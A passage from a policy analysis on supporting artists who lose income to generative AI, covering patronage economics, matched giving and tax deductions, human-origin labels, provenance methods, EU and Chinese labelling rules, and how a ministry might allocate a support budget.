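Fans and foundations can start paying artists at any time, whereas a levy requires legislation and licences have to be negotiated. Private money for the arts is already substantial and has been growing, but most of it goes to institutions or a few popular creators. The available figures don't show how much reaches people who have lost work to AI.

### Foundations and wealthy donors

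Americans gave $27.31 billion to arts, culture and humanities organisations in 2025, 4.7% more than in 2024 after inflation, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*. A 1% fall in these donations would cost these organisations more than abolishing the National Endowment for the Arts, which has a budget of $207 million.

The longer trend is weaker. In The NonProfit Times' *Giving USA*, a researcher who works on the estimates says arts giving has grown 33% in real terms since 2005, the slowest growth of any cause except religion. The United States relies on donations more than most European countries do, so a European ministry shouldn't expect similar sums.

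Giving USA counts only gifts to registered charities, so its total includes a donation to a museum but not a cheque to an illustrator. Large donors are also becoming more important. Fortune (2026) reports that the causes wealthy Americans favour did better than usual in 2025, while giving by less affluent people lagged. Charities quoted in KBSI's *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* said they had relied on big gifts, which depend on a strong stock market. If AI companies' shares are pushing the market up, AI could be increasing gifts to museums while reducing commissions for illustrators. Giving USA's figures can't confirm this, because they don't separate AI's effect from other influences on share prices.

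### Memberships and private commissions

Fans pay creators more than $2 billion a year through Patreon, an American membership website, according to Axios' *Patreon crosses $10 billion creator payment milestone* (2025). Backlinko puts the 2020 figure at $800 million. Clark's *Can Patreon un-enshittify the internet?* reports that the site has more than 300,000 creators, so the average creator receives roughly $560 a month.

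Podcasters make up around a sixth of Patreon's creators but receive nearly a third of the money, according to Net Influencer's *Patreon Reports Podcasters Earned $629M on Platform in 2025, Up 33% Y-o-Y*, which counts about 47,000 of them. Tubefilter (2026) reports that one, Joe Budden, earns $1 million a month. The growth in podcasters' earnings is therefore poor evidence that illustrators are gaining supporters.

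Even so, for some artists, fans may be more realistic patrons than arts councils. In a survey of 689 British comics creators described in The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International*, only 6% had received arts council money, and 36% believed or knew they had lost work or income to AI.

Private commissions, such as family portraits, are partly ordinary purchases, and count as patronage only if the buyer pays more than the picture alone is worth to them. They leave few public records, so their total is hard to estimate. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) reports on a survey of illustrators, many of whom still take private commissions and sell prints. Median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but falling for part-time ones.

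### Why a few people get most of the money

The American economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how small differences in talent can produce huge differences in income. If ten singers perform in ten halls of 500 seats, all ten can sell out, because the best singer has no more seats to offer than the others. If the same 5,000 listeners each buy one recording instead, and 60% of them agree on who is best, that singer sells 3,000 recordings and the other nine sell an average of about 220 each, even if they are nearly as good.

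ArtsJournal's *The superstar economy* (2014) says this result requires that people broadly agree on what is best and that the seller can reach millions. Modern dance, which mostly takes place in small venues, is therefore less unequal than recorded music. Ormerod, in *The economics of superstars*, adds that people like to talk about the films their friends have seen, which makes popular work even more popular. Ormerod also points out that the arts were very unequal long before AI. AI could still increase that inequality.

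Memberships fit Rosen's model because a bonus episode takes the same effort for 100 supporters as for 100,000. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, analysed monthly earnings data bought from Patreon. Above a fairly low income, the earnings roughly follow a power law:

share of creators earning at least *x* ∝ 1 ÷ *x*^(α − 1)

A lower α means more inequality. If α is 2, an income ten times as high is ten times as rare, so for every 1,000 creators earning at least $100 a month, about 10 earn at least $10,000. In 2024, α was between 1.8 and 1.94 for creators whose audience was on YouTube, Instagram, Twitch or Facebook.

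| Where the creator's audience is | Median monthly earnings, 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | $43 | $243 |
| Instagram | $53 | $216 |
| Patreon only | $55 | $307 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | $72 | $399 |

These medians leave out everyone who earned $10 or less, so the typical creator earns less than the table shows. The sample also excludes people with accounts on several social networks, who may earn more. About a third of creators hide their earnings, so Strauss and colleagues estimated those amounts from membership numbers and other details.

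They suggest that recommendation algorithms may cause some of the inequality. In their model, a fraction γ of attention goes to creators at random and the rest goes to creators in proportion to their existing popularity, which gives

α = 1 + 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

If half of all attention went to random creators, α would be 3, and an income ten times as high would be a hundred times as rare. With no random attention, α would be 2, the lowest value the model allows, so the model alone cannot explain the estimates below 2. One possible explanation the researchers raise is that popular creators also persuade a larger share of their followers to pay.

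Earnings are more equal in comics, writing and music than in animation and podcasts. Earnings from private commissions should be even more equal, because a popular portrait painter soon runs out of hours and has to turn customers away.

### How many supporters replace lost commissions

British visual artists earned a median of £12,500 (about €14,400 at €1.15 to the pound) from self-employment in 2023, according to *New Report* (2024) by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

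The median loss to AI may well be zero, since fewer than half of the respondents in each of three surveys reported a loss. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12% lost income, while a newer survey in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* found 22% among visual creators. In British figures from Publishers Weekly, 37% of illustrators said AI had reduced their earnings. A more useful example is an artist on the median income who has lost commissions worth a third of it, or €4,800 a year.

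A new creator on Patreon who charges €5 a month pays the site 10%, plus 3.4% and €0.35 for payment processing, according to Patreon's *Creator fees overview*. That leaves €3.98, before any tax on the fees. Monthly bank transfers cost the creator another €6 a year.

supporters needed = (4,800 + 6) ÷ (12 × 3.98) ≈ 101

Outside the United States, Apple takes 30% of the price of memberships bought in Patreon's iPhone app, according to Patreon's *A standard platform fee for new creators*. If every supporter joined that way, the artist would keep €3 from each payment and need 134 supporters.

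Whether 101 is a lot depends on the size of the artist's audience.

| Followers | Share who must pay €5 a month |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

Strauss and colleagues couldn't measure what share of followers become supporters, but their earnings data suggest that few artists would reach the target. The artist needs about €400 a month (roughly $460), which is six to eleven times the median earnings for 2024. A rough calculation from their Instagram figures suggests that fewer than one in ten creators in their sample earn that much.

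The artist also has to keep the supporters. If 5% cancel each month, five new ones must join to keep the number at 101.

Private commissions could replace the income with far fewer customers. Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* gives a typical British day rate of £350, so 12 days of work a year would be enough. But it is hard to find private customers who will pay a professional rate when AI can make a pet portrait for free.

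Larger losses are much harder to make up through patronage. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that British photographers who lost commissions to AI estimated their losses at an average of £34,900 each. A photographer would need about 840 supporters to replace that amount. However, only a fifth of the photographers' association responded, and a few very large losses could account for much of the average.

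### What supporters pay for

A business that needs a picture for a flyer can use any suitable picture, but supporters often want something a cheaper picture doesn't provide. Some want a particular illustrator to keep working. Others pay for access, such as early sketches or a conversation with the artist. And some want a work to exist that nobody would otherwise finance, such as a film in a language with few speakers.

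Crowdfunding can help with the last of these. On Kickstarter, an American crowdfunding site, backers pay only if a project reaches its target. A thousand people can each pledge 30 towards a 30,000 film without worrying that they will pay and the others won't. This reduces the free-rider problem, though people who pledge nothing can still watch the film later if it is free.

These motives give only partial protection against AI. Chatbots can answer fans' messages, so AI can imitate part of the relationship. Personal contact also takes time. Ten minutes a month for each of 101 supporters comes to about 17 hours, so the artist earns around €24 an hour before counting the time spent drawing. A backer who only wants the film to exist may be happy for AI to make it at a tenth of the cost.

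AI can also reduce patronage at an earlier stage, when people first discover an artist. Clark says artists usually succeed on Patreon by building an audience with free work elsewhere, then offering the keenest fans something extra. Social networks have made this harder by filling people's feeds with recommendations instead of posts from accounts they follow. AI adds competition for attention, as it did for illustrators on Pixiv. To get 100 patrons, an artist with 7,000 followers instead of 10,000 needs about 1.4% of them to pay instead of 1%.

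Payments on Patreon grew while generative AI spread, which is encouraging, but they might have grown faster without it. Patreon could test this by comparing new memberships for illustrators and potters before and after image generators improved. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the idea that patronage withstands AI remains a reasonable guess.

### Fatigue, taste and fake artists

If many artists lose commissions at once, they will ask the same fans for help. The country in the levy example had 60,000 eligible creators. Finding 101 supporters for each would take about 6 million memberships, nearly a quarter of Patreon's 25 million worldwide. Some fans would give more, but others would drop one artist to support another. There are no data on how often this already happens because of AI.

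Patrons also influence what artists make. An artist who gets €4,800 from one collector can lose all of it after a disagreement, while an artist with 101 supporters loses about 1% when one leaves. But an artist whose supporters joined for drawings of dragons may still hesitate to spend a year on anything else.

AI-made accounts can compete for the same money. One person could run 200 invented artists, each with its own style and life story, and earn a good living with only ten supporters for each. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Patreon Lays Off 20% of Staff, Cites AI Shift* that Patreon limits how AI-generated work can earn money. Enforcing such rules requires knowing how a work was made, which can be difficult even when the creator is famous. Clark mentions unconfirmed speculation that AI helped produce material on Bob Dylan's $5-a-month page.

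### When AI companies are the patrons

AI companies support artists with grants, festivals, commissions and free access to their tools. In 2024 Runway, an American maker of video generators, announced a fund for films made with AI. It started with $5 million and offered grants from $5,000 to more than $1 million. The initial sum is about the size of the Irish bursary round that supported 258 artists. The AI industry's total support is hard to establish, because Giving USA's figure for corporate donations, $43.67 billion in 2025, covers every industry and cause, and free software has no agreed value to an artist who wouldn't have bought it.

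Such programmes can help film-makers who want to use AI, but they are unlikely to help an illustrator who refuses to. They also benefit the company, which gets publicity, feedback on its product and artists who can speak well of it in debates about copyright.

In November 2024, artists testing OpenAI's video generator Sora briefly gave the public access to it in protest. They said in an open letter that hundreds of artists were providing unpaid testing and publicity, and that OpenAI had to approve any output before artists could share it. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that it also supported artists through grants and events.

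An artist or arts organisation considering money from an AI company should check whether the contract restricts criticism, lets the company train on the work or requires the use of its tools. An independent panel can choose the recipients, and the company can pay the full sum in advance so that it can't threaten to withdraw the money. A collecting society negotiating licence fees with an AI company should be especially careful about accepting that company's sponsorship, because members may wonder whether the society agreed to a lower fee in return.

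### Matched giving and tax deductions

Governments can try to increase patronage by adding to each donation. A 2007 study by the economists Dean Karlan and John List examined fundraising letters sent to about 50,000 past donors to an American campaigning charity. An offer to match gifts raised donations per letter by 19%. Offering two or three dollars for each dollar given worked no better than offering one.

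If an arts ministry got the same response, a one-for-one match would compare with an ordinary grant as follows.

| | Donors give | Ministry gives | Artists receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Grant that doesn't affect donations | 100,000 | 119,000 | 219,000 |
| One-for-one match | 119,000 | 119,000 | 238,000 |

The match brings in 19,000 more than the grant, so most of the apparent doubling is public money. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul also reported in 2011 that, in an experiment with 14,000 opera-goers in Munich, people gave more of their own money when the letter only mentioned a large gift from another donor than when it offered to use that gift to match donations. A ministry might therefore do better to announce its grant and then invite the public to add to it.

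Matching also favours artists who are already popular. If one star has 10,000 supporters at €5 a month and 99 other artists have 10 each, the star gets 91% of the matching money. A limit of €400 a month per artist cuts that to about 7%. The ministry would have to check that supporters are real. An artist who secretly pays €5 into their own Patreon account loses €1.02 in fees but collects €5 in matching money, and software can repeat this across thousands of accounts.

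Tax deductions work by making a gift cheaper. For someone who pays 40% tax, a deductible gift of €100 costs €60. What the government gets for its money depends on how strongly donors respond:

giving with the deduction = giving without it ÷ (1 − tax rate)^response

A response of 1 means that giving rises by about 1% when its cost falls by 1%. If donations are deductible at a tax rate of 40%, donations of 100 would then rise to 167, so charities would gain 67 and the government would lose 67 in tax. Some American studies have found responses of about 1 or more. Miguel Almunia and colleagues (2020), using British tax returns, estimated about 0.3. With that response, donations would rise only to 117, so charities would gain 17 and the government would lose 47. These estimates cover charities in general, and arts donors may respond differently.

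Deductions also give the biggest discount to people with the highest tax rates, who tend to choose established institutions. Fortune reports that from 2026 virtually all American taxpayers have some tax incentive to give, which may bring in more small donors. But memberships and private commissions normally don't qualify for a deduction because the money goes to an individual rather than a charity. An illustrators' association could set up a charity that accepts deductible gifts and awards grants to artists who have lost commissions. The charity would have to choose among applicants, as a public funder does.

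## Designing labels and certificates of human origin

Supporters often pay an illustrator because they believe the illustrator drew the pictures. A label or certificate can support that belief, but it brings in money only if buyers trust it and will pay more for human work. Most people say they would pay more, but experiments with real money suggest that many of them wouldn't.

### What people choose without labels

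In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from American creative writing programmes, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. The researchers gave AI models from 2024 the same instructions, and also fine-tuned one model (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of those authors. Judges then compared pairs of passages without knowing which came from AI.

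| Pairs in which most judges preferred the human passage | Ordinary AI models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 28 expert writers | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| 131 other readers | 44.0% | 31.1% |

The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it learned from all of an author's books, while the writers saw 20 excerpts. Imitating a short passage is also much easier than writing a good novel. But the models tested are now two years old, so the experts' strong preference for human writing over ordinary AI output may not hold for current models.

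In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a small market for computer games with 1,025 Americans. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI programmer, and an AI made other games on its own. Buyers then bid real money to play a game for at least a minute. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Creative professionals expected their own games to sell for 17 cents more than the AI's, but their games sold for less. Because AI wrote the code for every game, the study tests the value of human design, not of work made entirely by hand.

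### What changes when buyers know

Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same AI-written story. Half believed that an acclaimed author had written it, and half learned that ChatGPT had. Halfway through, the researchers asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending. A computer then drew a random price, and readers bought the ending at that price only if they had offered at least that much, so they had no reason to understate its value to them.

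The AI label modestly but clearly lowered readers' ratings of the story, by 0.28 standard deviations. Their offers were only 0.2 cents lower, from an average of about 18 cents, and that difference could easily be chance. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing didn't do so. However, all these readers had already started the story, and a label may matter more to someone choosing a book in a shop.

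There is some evidence of a premium for human-made music. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) tested 1,248 German-speaking listeners in *When Music is Made by AI*. Those who didn't know a song's origin slightly preferred the AI music and valued it as highly as human music. Disclosing that the music was AI-made reduced both how much listeners liked it and what they would pay for it. The experiment took place in 2024, and pop listeners mainly drove the effect, according to the researchers' May 2026 summary in ProMarket. Their earlier experiment, with 425 people and electronic dance music, found no penalty for the AI label. Nor did another team's test of pop songs, according to PsyPost, so the premium isn't certain even in pop.

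Labels can also change how people listen. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes research by Wu and Holmes with 399 Americans. Listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when a piece carried the label "Composer: AI", even if a person had composed it. Wrongly labeling a musician's work as AI may therefore reduce listeners' engagement with it as well as its sales.

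### Stated opinions and actual sales

Surveys suggest much stronger demand for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for it. Wendel reports that 80% of the 9,000 people in the Deezer and Ipsos survey of November 2026 wanted labels on AI music, including music made partly with AI. But only 41% of the streaming users among them wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks.

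In the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), 88% of people said they preferred human-made music, but the preference disappeared within a minute of listening. They were still 15 to 25% less willing to endorse AI music, even when they had enjoyed it. A label might therefore help a human musician more when people recommend music to friends than when they listen privately.

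Data from Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, seem to show a big sales premium for games that disclose no AI content. Steam has required developers to disclose AI content since January 2024. Game Oracle analysed 9,879 games released in 2025, using the number of reviews as a rough measure of sales, PC Gamer reports. After adjusting for publisher, developer experience and type of game, it found that games that disclosed AI had about 53% fewer reviews. *Three years of AI on Steam*, by fragwyz, covers 53,597 games and finds that those with AI labels reached 100 reviews at only 55% of the rate of other games.

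Neither result shows that the label reduced sales, since developers with little money may use more AI and also make less appealing games. According to the passage thegeek.games quotes, a hidden factor could explain Game Oracle's result if it raised the odds of using AI 2.7-fold and cut reviews by 22%. A tight budget could plausibly have both effects.

Steam's records could support a test that comes closer to isolating the label's effect on sales. About 22% of the higher-earning AI games in fragwyz's data added the label after release, many of them around a rule change in January 2026. The test would compare these games' sales just before and after the label appeared, and also compare them with sales of similar games over the same weeks.

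### How hidden origin can drive out human work

A premium for human-made work doesn't help artists if buyers can't tell which works are human-made. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. Buyers who can't recognise a good car will pay only what a car of average quality is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling them.

Suppose people would pay 100 for a portrait by a human artist and 40 for one by AI, but can't tell them apart. If *h* is the share of portraits that people made, a buyer will offer at most

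price = 40 + 60 × *h*

An artist who needs 80 per portrait can carry on only if at least two-thirds of portraits are human-made. If only half are, the price is 70 and artists start to leave. As their share shrinks, the price falls towards 40. Buyers who would have paid an artist 90 can no longer find one they trust.

Something like this could happen to books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that readers can suspect any title on Amazon of being AI-generated when they can't verify its origin. Well-known authors have some protection because their readers already trust them, but new authors don't.

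Buyers may also be too trusting. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found in experiments that people tended to credit the pictures they liked to human artists, whatever their origin. Music Business Worldwide mentions The Velvet Sundown, an act that passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before its operators confirmed that AI had generated the music. In such cases, the best AI work earns the premium that buyers pay for human work.

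If buyers value human and AI portraits equally, labeling the human ones won't help the artist. In that case, the artist loses sales because AI portraits are cheaper, not because buyers don't know which portraits are human-made.

### When a label holds

A label of human origin works if honest makers find it worth having and cheats don't:

honest maker's cost of proof < premium < cheat's cost of faking proof + chance of getting caught × penalty

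In the portrait example, the premium is 60. Suppose an honest artist spends 10 on recording the work and getting a certificate, while a cheat spends 20 on fake sketches.

| Cheats caught | Honest artists wrongly accused | Penalty | Honest artist's expected cost | Cheat's expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 200 | 10 | 80 | The label holds |
| 10% | 0% | 200 | 10 | 40 | Cheating pays |
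| 10% | 0% | 500 | 10 | 70 | The label holds |
| 10% | 10% | 500 | 60 | 70 | Honest artists gain nothing |

A heavier penalty can make up for a weaker detector, but only if the detector rarely flags honest people. Banning one pen name is a weak penalty for a seller who has 20, so certificates should belong to an identifiable person rather than an account.

AI can also lower the cost of faking proof. If an image generator produces the fake sketches for 2 instead of 20, the cheat's expected cost in the first row falls from 80 to 62, barely above the premium. If the premium is only 5, an honest artist won't spend 10 on proof. Certifying the artist once a year instead of certifying each picture could solve that, since an annual fee of 50 comes to 1 per picture for an artist who makes 50 a year.

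A platform may not want to enforce such a system. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that requires creators to declare AI use and punishes those its imperfect detector catches hiding it. Requiring disclosure benefits the platform only while AI is useful but not dominant and has a moderate cost advantage. As AI improves, the platform relaxes enforcement and eventually gives it up. Enforcement may therefore fade when human artists need it most, which is a reason to require the scheme by law or have a creators' association run it.

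### Five ways to show where a work came from

| Method | What it can establish | How it handles mixed human and AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | What the maker admits | As precisely as the form allows |
| Detection software | That a work resembles AI output | Poorly, because partial use is harder to detect |
| Watermark | That a particular AI system produced some of the work | Can reveal AI material but not what a person added |
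| Signed file history | Which devices and programs handled the file | Well, if every program records its part |
| Human-made certificate | That a person vouches for the work | Depends on which uses of AI it permits |

**Self-declaration** costs almost nothing to run, but it penalises developers who are honest. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of games that disclosed it than in those of comparable games. Steam's label can also cover anything from a single AI painting to a game that AI generates as people play. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports that Steam narrowed the rule after a backlash. Since January 2026 it has covered only AI content that ships with the game, so developers no longer have to disclose AI tools they use only behind the scenes.

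**Detection software** for music looks for subtle flaws that AI generators leave in the sound, as Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?* explains. Developers must keep updating it as the generators change. Wu and colleagues cite 2023 studies in which leading detectors were often less than 80% accurate. Those figures are out of date because both the detectors and the AI systems have improved since.

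Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when it checks a large number of works. If a streaming service receives 90,000 human-made tracks a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them as AI, that is 90 tracks a day, or about 33,000 a year. Anyone buying a detector should ask for separate error rates for human work it flags and AI work it misses, because a single "accuracy" figure can hide a high rate of either error.

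**Watermarks** are hidden signals that an AI developer adds to its model's output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a method for text in 2023. The software uses each word to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words, then makes the AI more likely to choose a green word next. If the two lists are equally long, a human writer who doesn't know them will use about 100 green words in a text of 200, with a standard deviation of 7. A text with 140 green words is 5.7 standard deviations above that average. If the test flags only texts more than 4 standard deviations above it, about one human text in 30,000 would be wrongly flagged.

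But the signal is easy to weaken. If someone rewrites 60% of the AI text, the 80 surviving words contain about 56 green ones and the 120 new words about 60. The total of 116 is only 2.3 standard deviations above normal, so the text passes as human. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can also switch the watermark off. A watermark is therefore good evidence that AI was involved, but its absence is no evidence that a person made the work.

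**Signed file histories** follow a standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program attaches a record to the file and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The record includes a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone later changes the picture, the code no longer matches the file unless the program they use adds a new signed entry. An illustrator could use this history to show a client which parts of a picture came from a drawing program and which came from an image generator.

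However, a screenshot loses the image's whole history, and a camera will sign a photograph of an AI picture on a screen. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken. The method is even less useful to novelists, since anyone can type out an AI-written chapter.

**Human-made certificates** label human work rather than AI work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched one called "Human Authored" in 2025. Authors who declare that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, may use a trademarked logo. The scheme relies mainly on the author's word, though the guild can act against misuse of its trademark.

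A stricter scheme could inspect dated drafts and interview a random sample of authors. Checking 5% of books at 200 each would add only 10 to the cost of each certificate. With the premium and faking cost from the portrait example, the penalty would have to exceed 800 to deter cheating, even if the scheme caught every fake it checked.

### What to do about mixed work

A label that offers only "human" or "AI" will mislead people about a song that a person wrote and AI mixed. Listeners care which tasks AI did. In the Deezer and Ipsos survey, 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Credits for each task, such as lyrics, vocals and mixing, would give listeners more information than a single label.

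A label on a picture can mark the parts that AI changed, an approach that *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) explores. The paper also cites Li and Lu, who found that people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money.

When only some items carry a warning, people trust the others more, according to evidence cited in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). If honest AI users label their work and cheats don't, the cheats benefit from that added trust. Certificates for human work may have the opposite effect and make honest artists without one look suspicious, so poor artists should be able to get them free.

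### The rules in December 2026

The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). AI providers must mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable form (FEDIL, *AI Act update*). Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start, according to Compliance Hub. Content published before August needs no label, according to FEDIL. The European Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking (COBALT).

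Readers and listeners may not see or hear these marks. The act requires a visible or audible disclosure mainly for deepfakes, which are realistic images, sound or video that could pass for genuine, and for text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Publishers don't have to label such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, an exemption that Usercentrics also describes. A deepfake in an obviously artistic work needs only a discreet notice. An AI-written romance novel or an AI picture of a dragon therefore normally needs no label that a buyer would notice, and novelists and illustrators can't rely on the act to protect them.

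China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI text, images, sound and video, as well as hidden information in the file. Online platforms have to check uploads for that information. If they find it, they label the work as AI-generated. If they don't, they label it as possibly AI-generated when the user declares AI use, and as suspected AI-generated when they find only other traces of AI. These three levels show uncertainty better than a single label, though someone who removes the hidden information and declares nothing may still avoid all of them.

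### Labels that inform and rules that move money

Most platforms use labels only to inform audiences. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that on YouTube, disclosing AI use doesn't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. Apple Music will put a "Made With AI" label on tracks whose suppliers declare that AI created a material part of the song, according to The Ankler.

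Spotify is starting to restrict AI artists as well as label them. In April 2026, it introduced verification badges, which AI artists can't get. In August, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) reported that Spotify would add an "AI Personas" label to artist profiles created by AI. The Ankler reports that Spotify will also keep those artists out of editorial playlists. But a badge only confirms who an artist is, so a real singer with one can still upload a song that AI wrote.

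Deezer has the strictest rules of the three music services. It uses its own detector to tag AI albums, more than 14 million so far, and keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of recommendations, playlists and charts. A filter due this month will let listeners remove such tracks from search results. The filter won't cover songs made with some AI assistance, because these are harder to detect (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*).

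The filter will probably do little for musicians' income at present. If the 41% of users who say they want one switched it on and played human music instead, the share of streams moving to human musicians would be

shift = AI share of genuine streams × 41%

On Deezer, where genuine listening to AI tracks is around 0.3% of all streams, that comes to about 0.12% of royalties, or €120,000 from a pool of €100 million. On a service where AI tracks had 10% of genuine streams, it would be €4.1 million from a pool of the same size. That is probably too high, because people who dislike AI music may already avoid it. Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations could matter more, since it affects every listener by default.

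The best evidence on whether informative labels protect human creators' income comes from the stock-image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied. The platform has required labels on AI images since it began admitting them, as Stanford GSB notes, but sales of human-made images still fell by about a third. The fall might have been larger without labels, but labels clearly weren't enough to protect sales where buyers just wanted a usable picture. A music service could measure the effect of labels directly by showing AI labels to a random half of its listeners and comparing how much each half's listening earns for human musicians.

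Labels can help even less when an illustrator's clients now make their own pictures with AI. A café owner who generates a flyer already knows it is AI-made. A visible AI label on the flyer would bring the illustrator work only if the café's customers minded enough for the owner to notice.

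## Choosing a mix of measures and checking that it works

Each measure fixes a different problem, so a ministry has to find out what has gone wrong before it can choose. Consider an illustrative country with 10,000 professional artists and €50 million a year to support them, or €5,000 each.

### Matching the measure to the problem

| Problem | Evidence to look for | Measure to try first |
|---|---|---|
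| Buyers can't tell human work from AI work | They pay more when they know a person made it | Certificates of human origin |
| People benefit from work they don't buy | Non-buyers accept paying taxes for it | Grants and public commissions |
| AI companies train on work without paying | Creators' works are in the training data and they get nothing | Licences or a levy |
| A temporary shock has cut incomes | The lost work is likely to come back | Income support with an end date |

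Some lost work, such as illustrating the flyers that café owners now make with AI, fits none of these rows because it probably won't return. The ministry can commission something else from the illustrators if the public would benefit from it. Otherwise, the illustrators need help finding other work.

The pandemic was a clearer case of a temporary shock. The British government committed £1.6 billion to its Culture Recovery Fund, and the research firm Ipsos compared organisations that received grants with similar unsuccessful applicants. According to the *Annex to Evaluation of the Culture Recovery Fund* (2022), funded organisations had 14% more staff and 41% more contractors in September 2021 than they would have had without the money. But about 60 to 70% of them would probably have survived anyway, many by cutting staff and the quality of their work. The effect on cash flow was largely limited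 to commercial organisations, because charities and public bodies could mostly have found the money elsewhere. A ministry planning emergency support should therefore ask applicants what other funds they can draw on.

### Cost per additional year of artistic work

To compare measures, the ministry can calculate

cost per additional year = spending ÷ extra full-time years of artistic work

A basic income of €16,900 that adds a quarter of a full-time year of work costs €67,600 per additional full-time year. The table compares this cost with that of other measures under two sets of assumptions.

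| Measure | Cost per artist | Extra years | Cost per additional year | Changed assumption | New cost per additional year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' emergency income | €8,450 | 0.4 | €21,125 | Clients never return: 0.1 | €84,500 |
| Certificate | €200 | 0.005 | €40,000 | Buyers pay no premium: 0 | No extra work at any price |
| Public commission | €12,000 | 0.2 | €60,000 | Most would have happened anyway: 0.1 | €120,000 |
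| Basic income | €16,900 | 0.25 | €67,600 | Less outside work to give up: 0.15 | €112,667 |
| Project grant | €15,000 | 0.2 | €75,000 | Better choice of projects: 0.3 | €50,000 |
| Equal payment from a levy | €5,000 | 0.05 | €100,000 | More artists drop a shift elsewhere: 0.1 | €50,000 |

Emergency income ranks first if one in five recipients would otherwise have left the arts for good, and if each of those who stay does two more years of full-time work. If their clients never come back, they leave when the payments stop. The ministry then gets only six months of extra work from each, which quadruples its cost per extra year of work.

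The commission pays for four months of work, and the table's starting assumption is that 60% of this time is extra artistic work. Commissions add artistic work more cheaply than the basic income as long as that share stays above about 53%. Certificates are cheap, but spending on them adds no more work once all 10,000 artists are certified, which costs €2 million and adds 50 years of work.

The result also depends on what counts as artistic work. The Irish Government reported 11 extra hours a week for its basic income, which is 0.275 of a 40-hour week, so each additional full-time year of artistic work costs about €61,500. Counting only the 5.3 extra hours spent making work raises the cost to about €127,500. In New York, the 3.9 extra hours that Noonan and Woronkowicz found imply a cost of about $123,000. A ministry that used the broad definition for one scheme and the narrow one for another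 could make either look twice as cost-effective.

The comparison between the basic income and commissions should also treat tax the same way for both. According to the Irish Government's figures, tax receipts and welfare savings cut the cost of the Irish pilot by nearly a third. A similar saving would bring €67,600 down to about €46,000. But artists also pay tax on commissions, so it would be unfair to compare a net cost for the basic income with a gross cost for commissions.

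Even a careful calculation doesn't show whether anyone saw the work. ArtsJournal's *How should we evaluate guaranteed income for artists* (2024) argues that a scheme should lead to good art that would not otherwise exist and that reaches an audience, even a small one. A year of work that costs €80,000 and reaches 5,000 people may be a better use of public money than one that costs €50,000 and reaches no one.

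### Spending the 50 million

Suppose the ministry finds evidence of all the problems except unpaid training, which it leaves to a separate levy. It might divide the budget like this.

| Measure | Million euros | Extra years, first assumptions | Extra years, changed assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Public commissions | 18 | 300 | 150 |
| Basic income | 20 | 296 | 178 |
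| Emergency income | 8 | 379 | 95 |
| Administration and evaluation | 2 | – | – |
| **Total** | **50** | **1,025** | **423** |

Spending everything on the basic income would add 740 years under the first assumptions and 444 under the changed ones. The mix does much better if the ministry is right about everything and slightly worse if it is wrong about everything. If the emergency income is the only part that does worse than assumed, the mix adds 741 years, about the same as the basic income alone. The mix's practical advantage is that the ministry can learn which parts work and move money between them.

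### Where measures help or undercut each other

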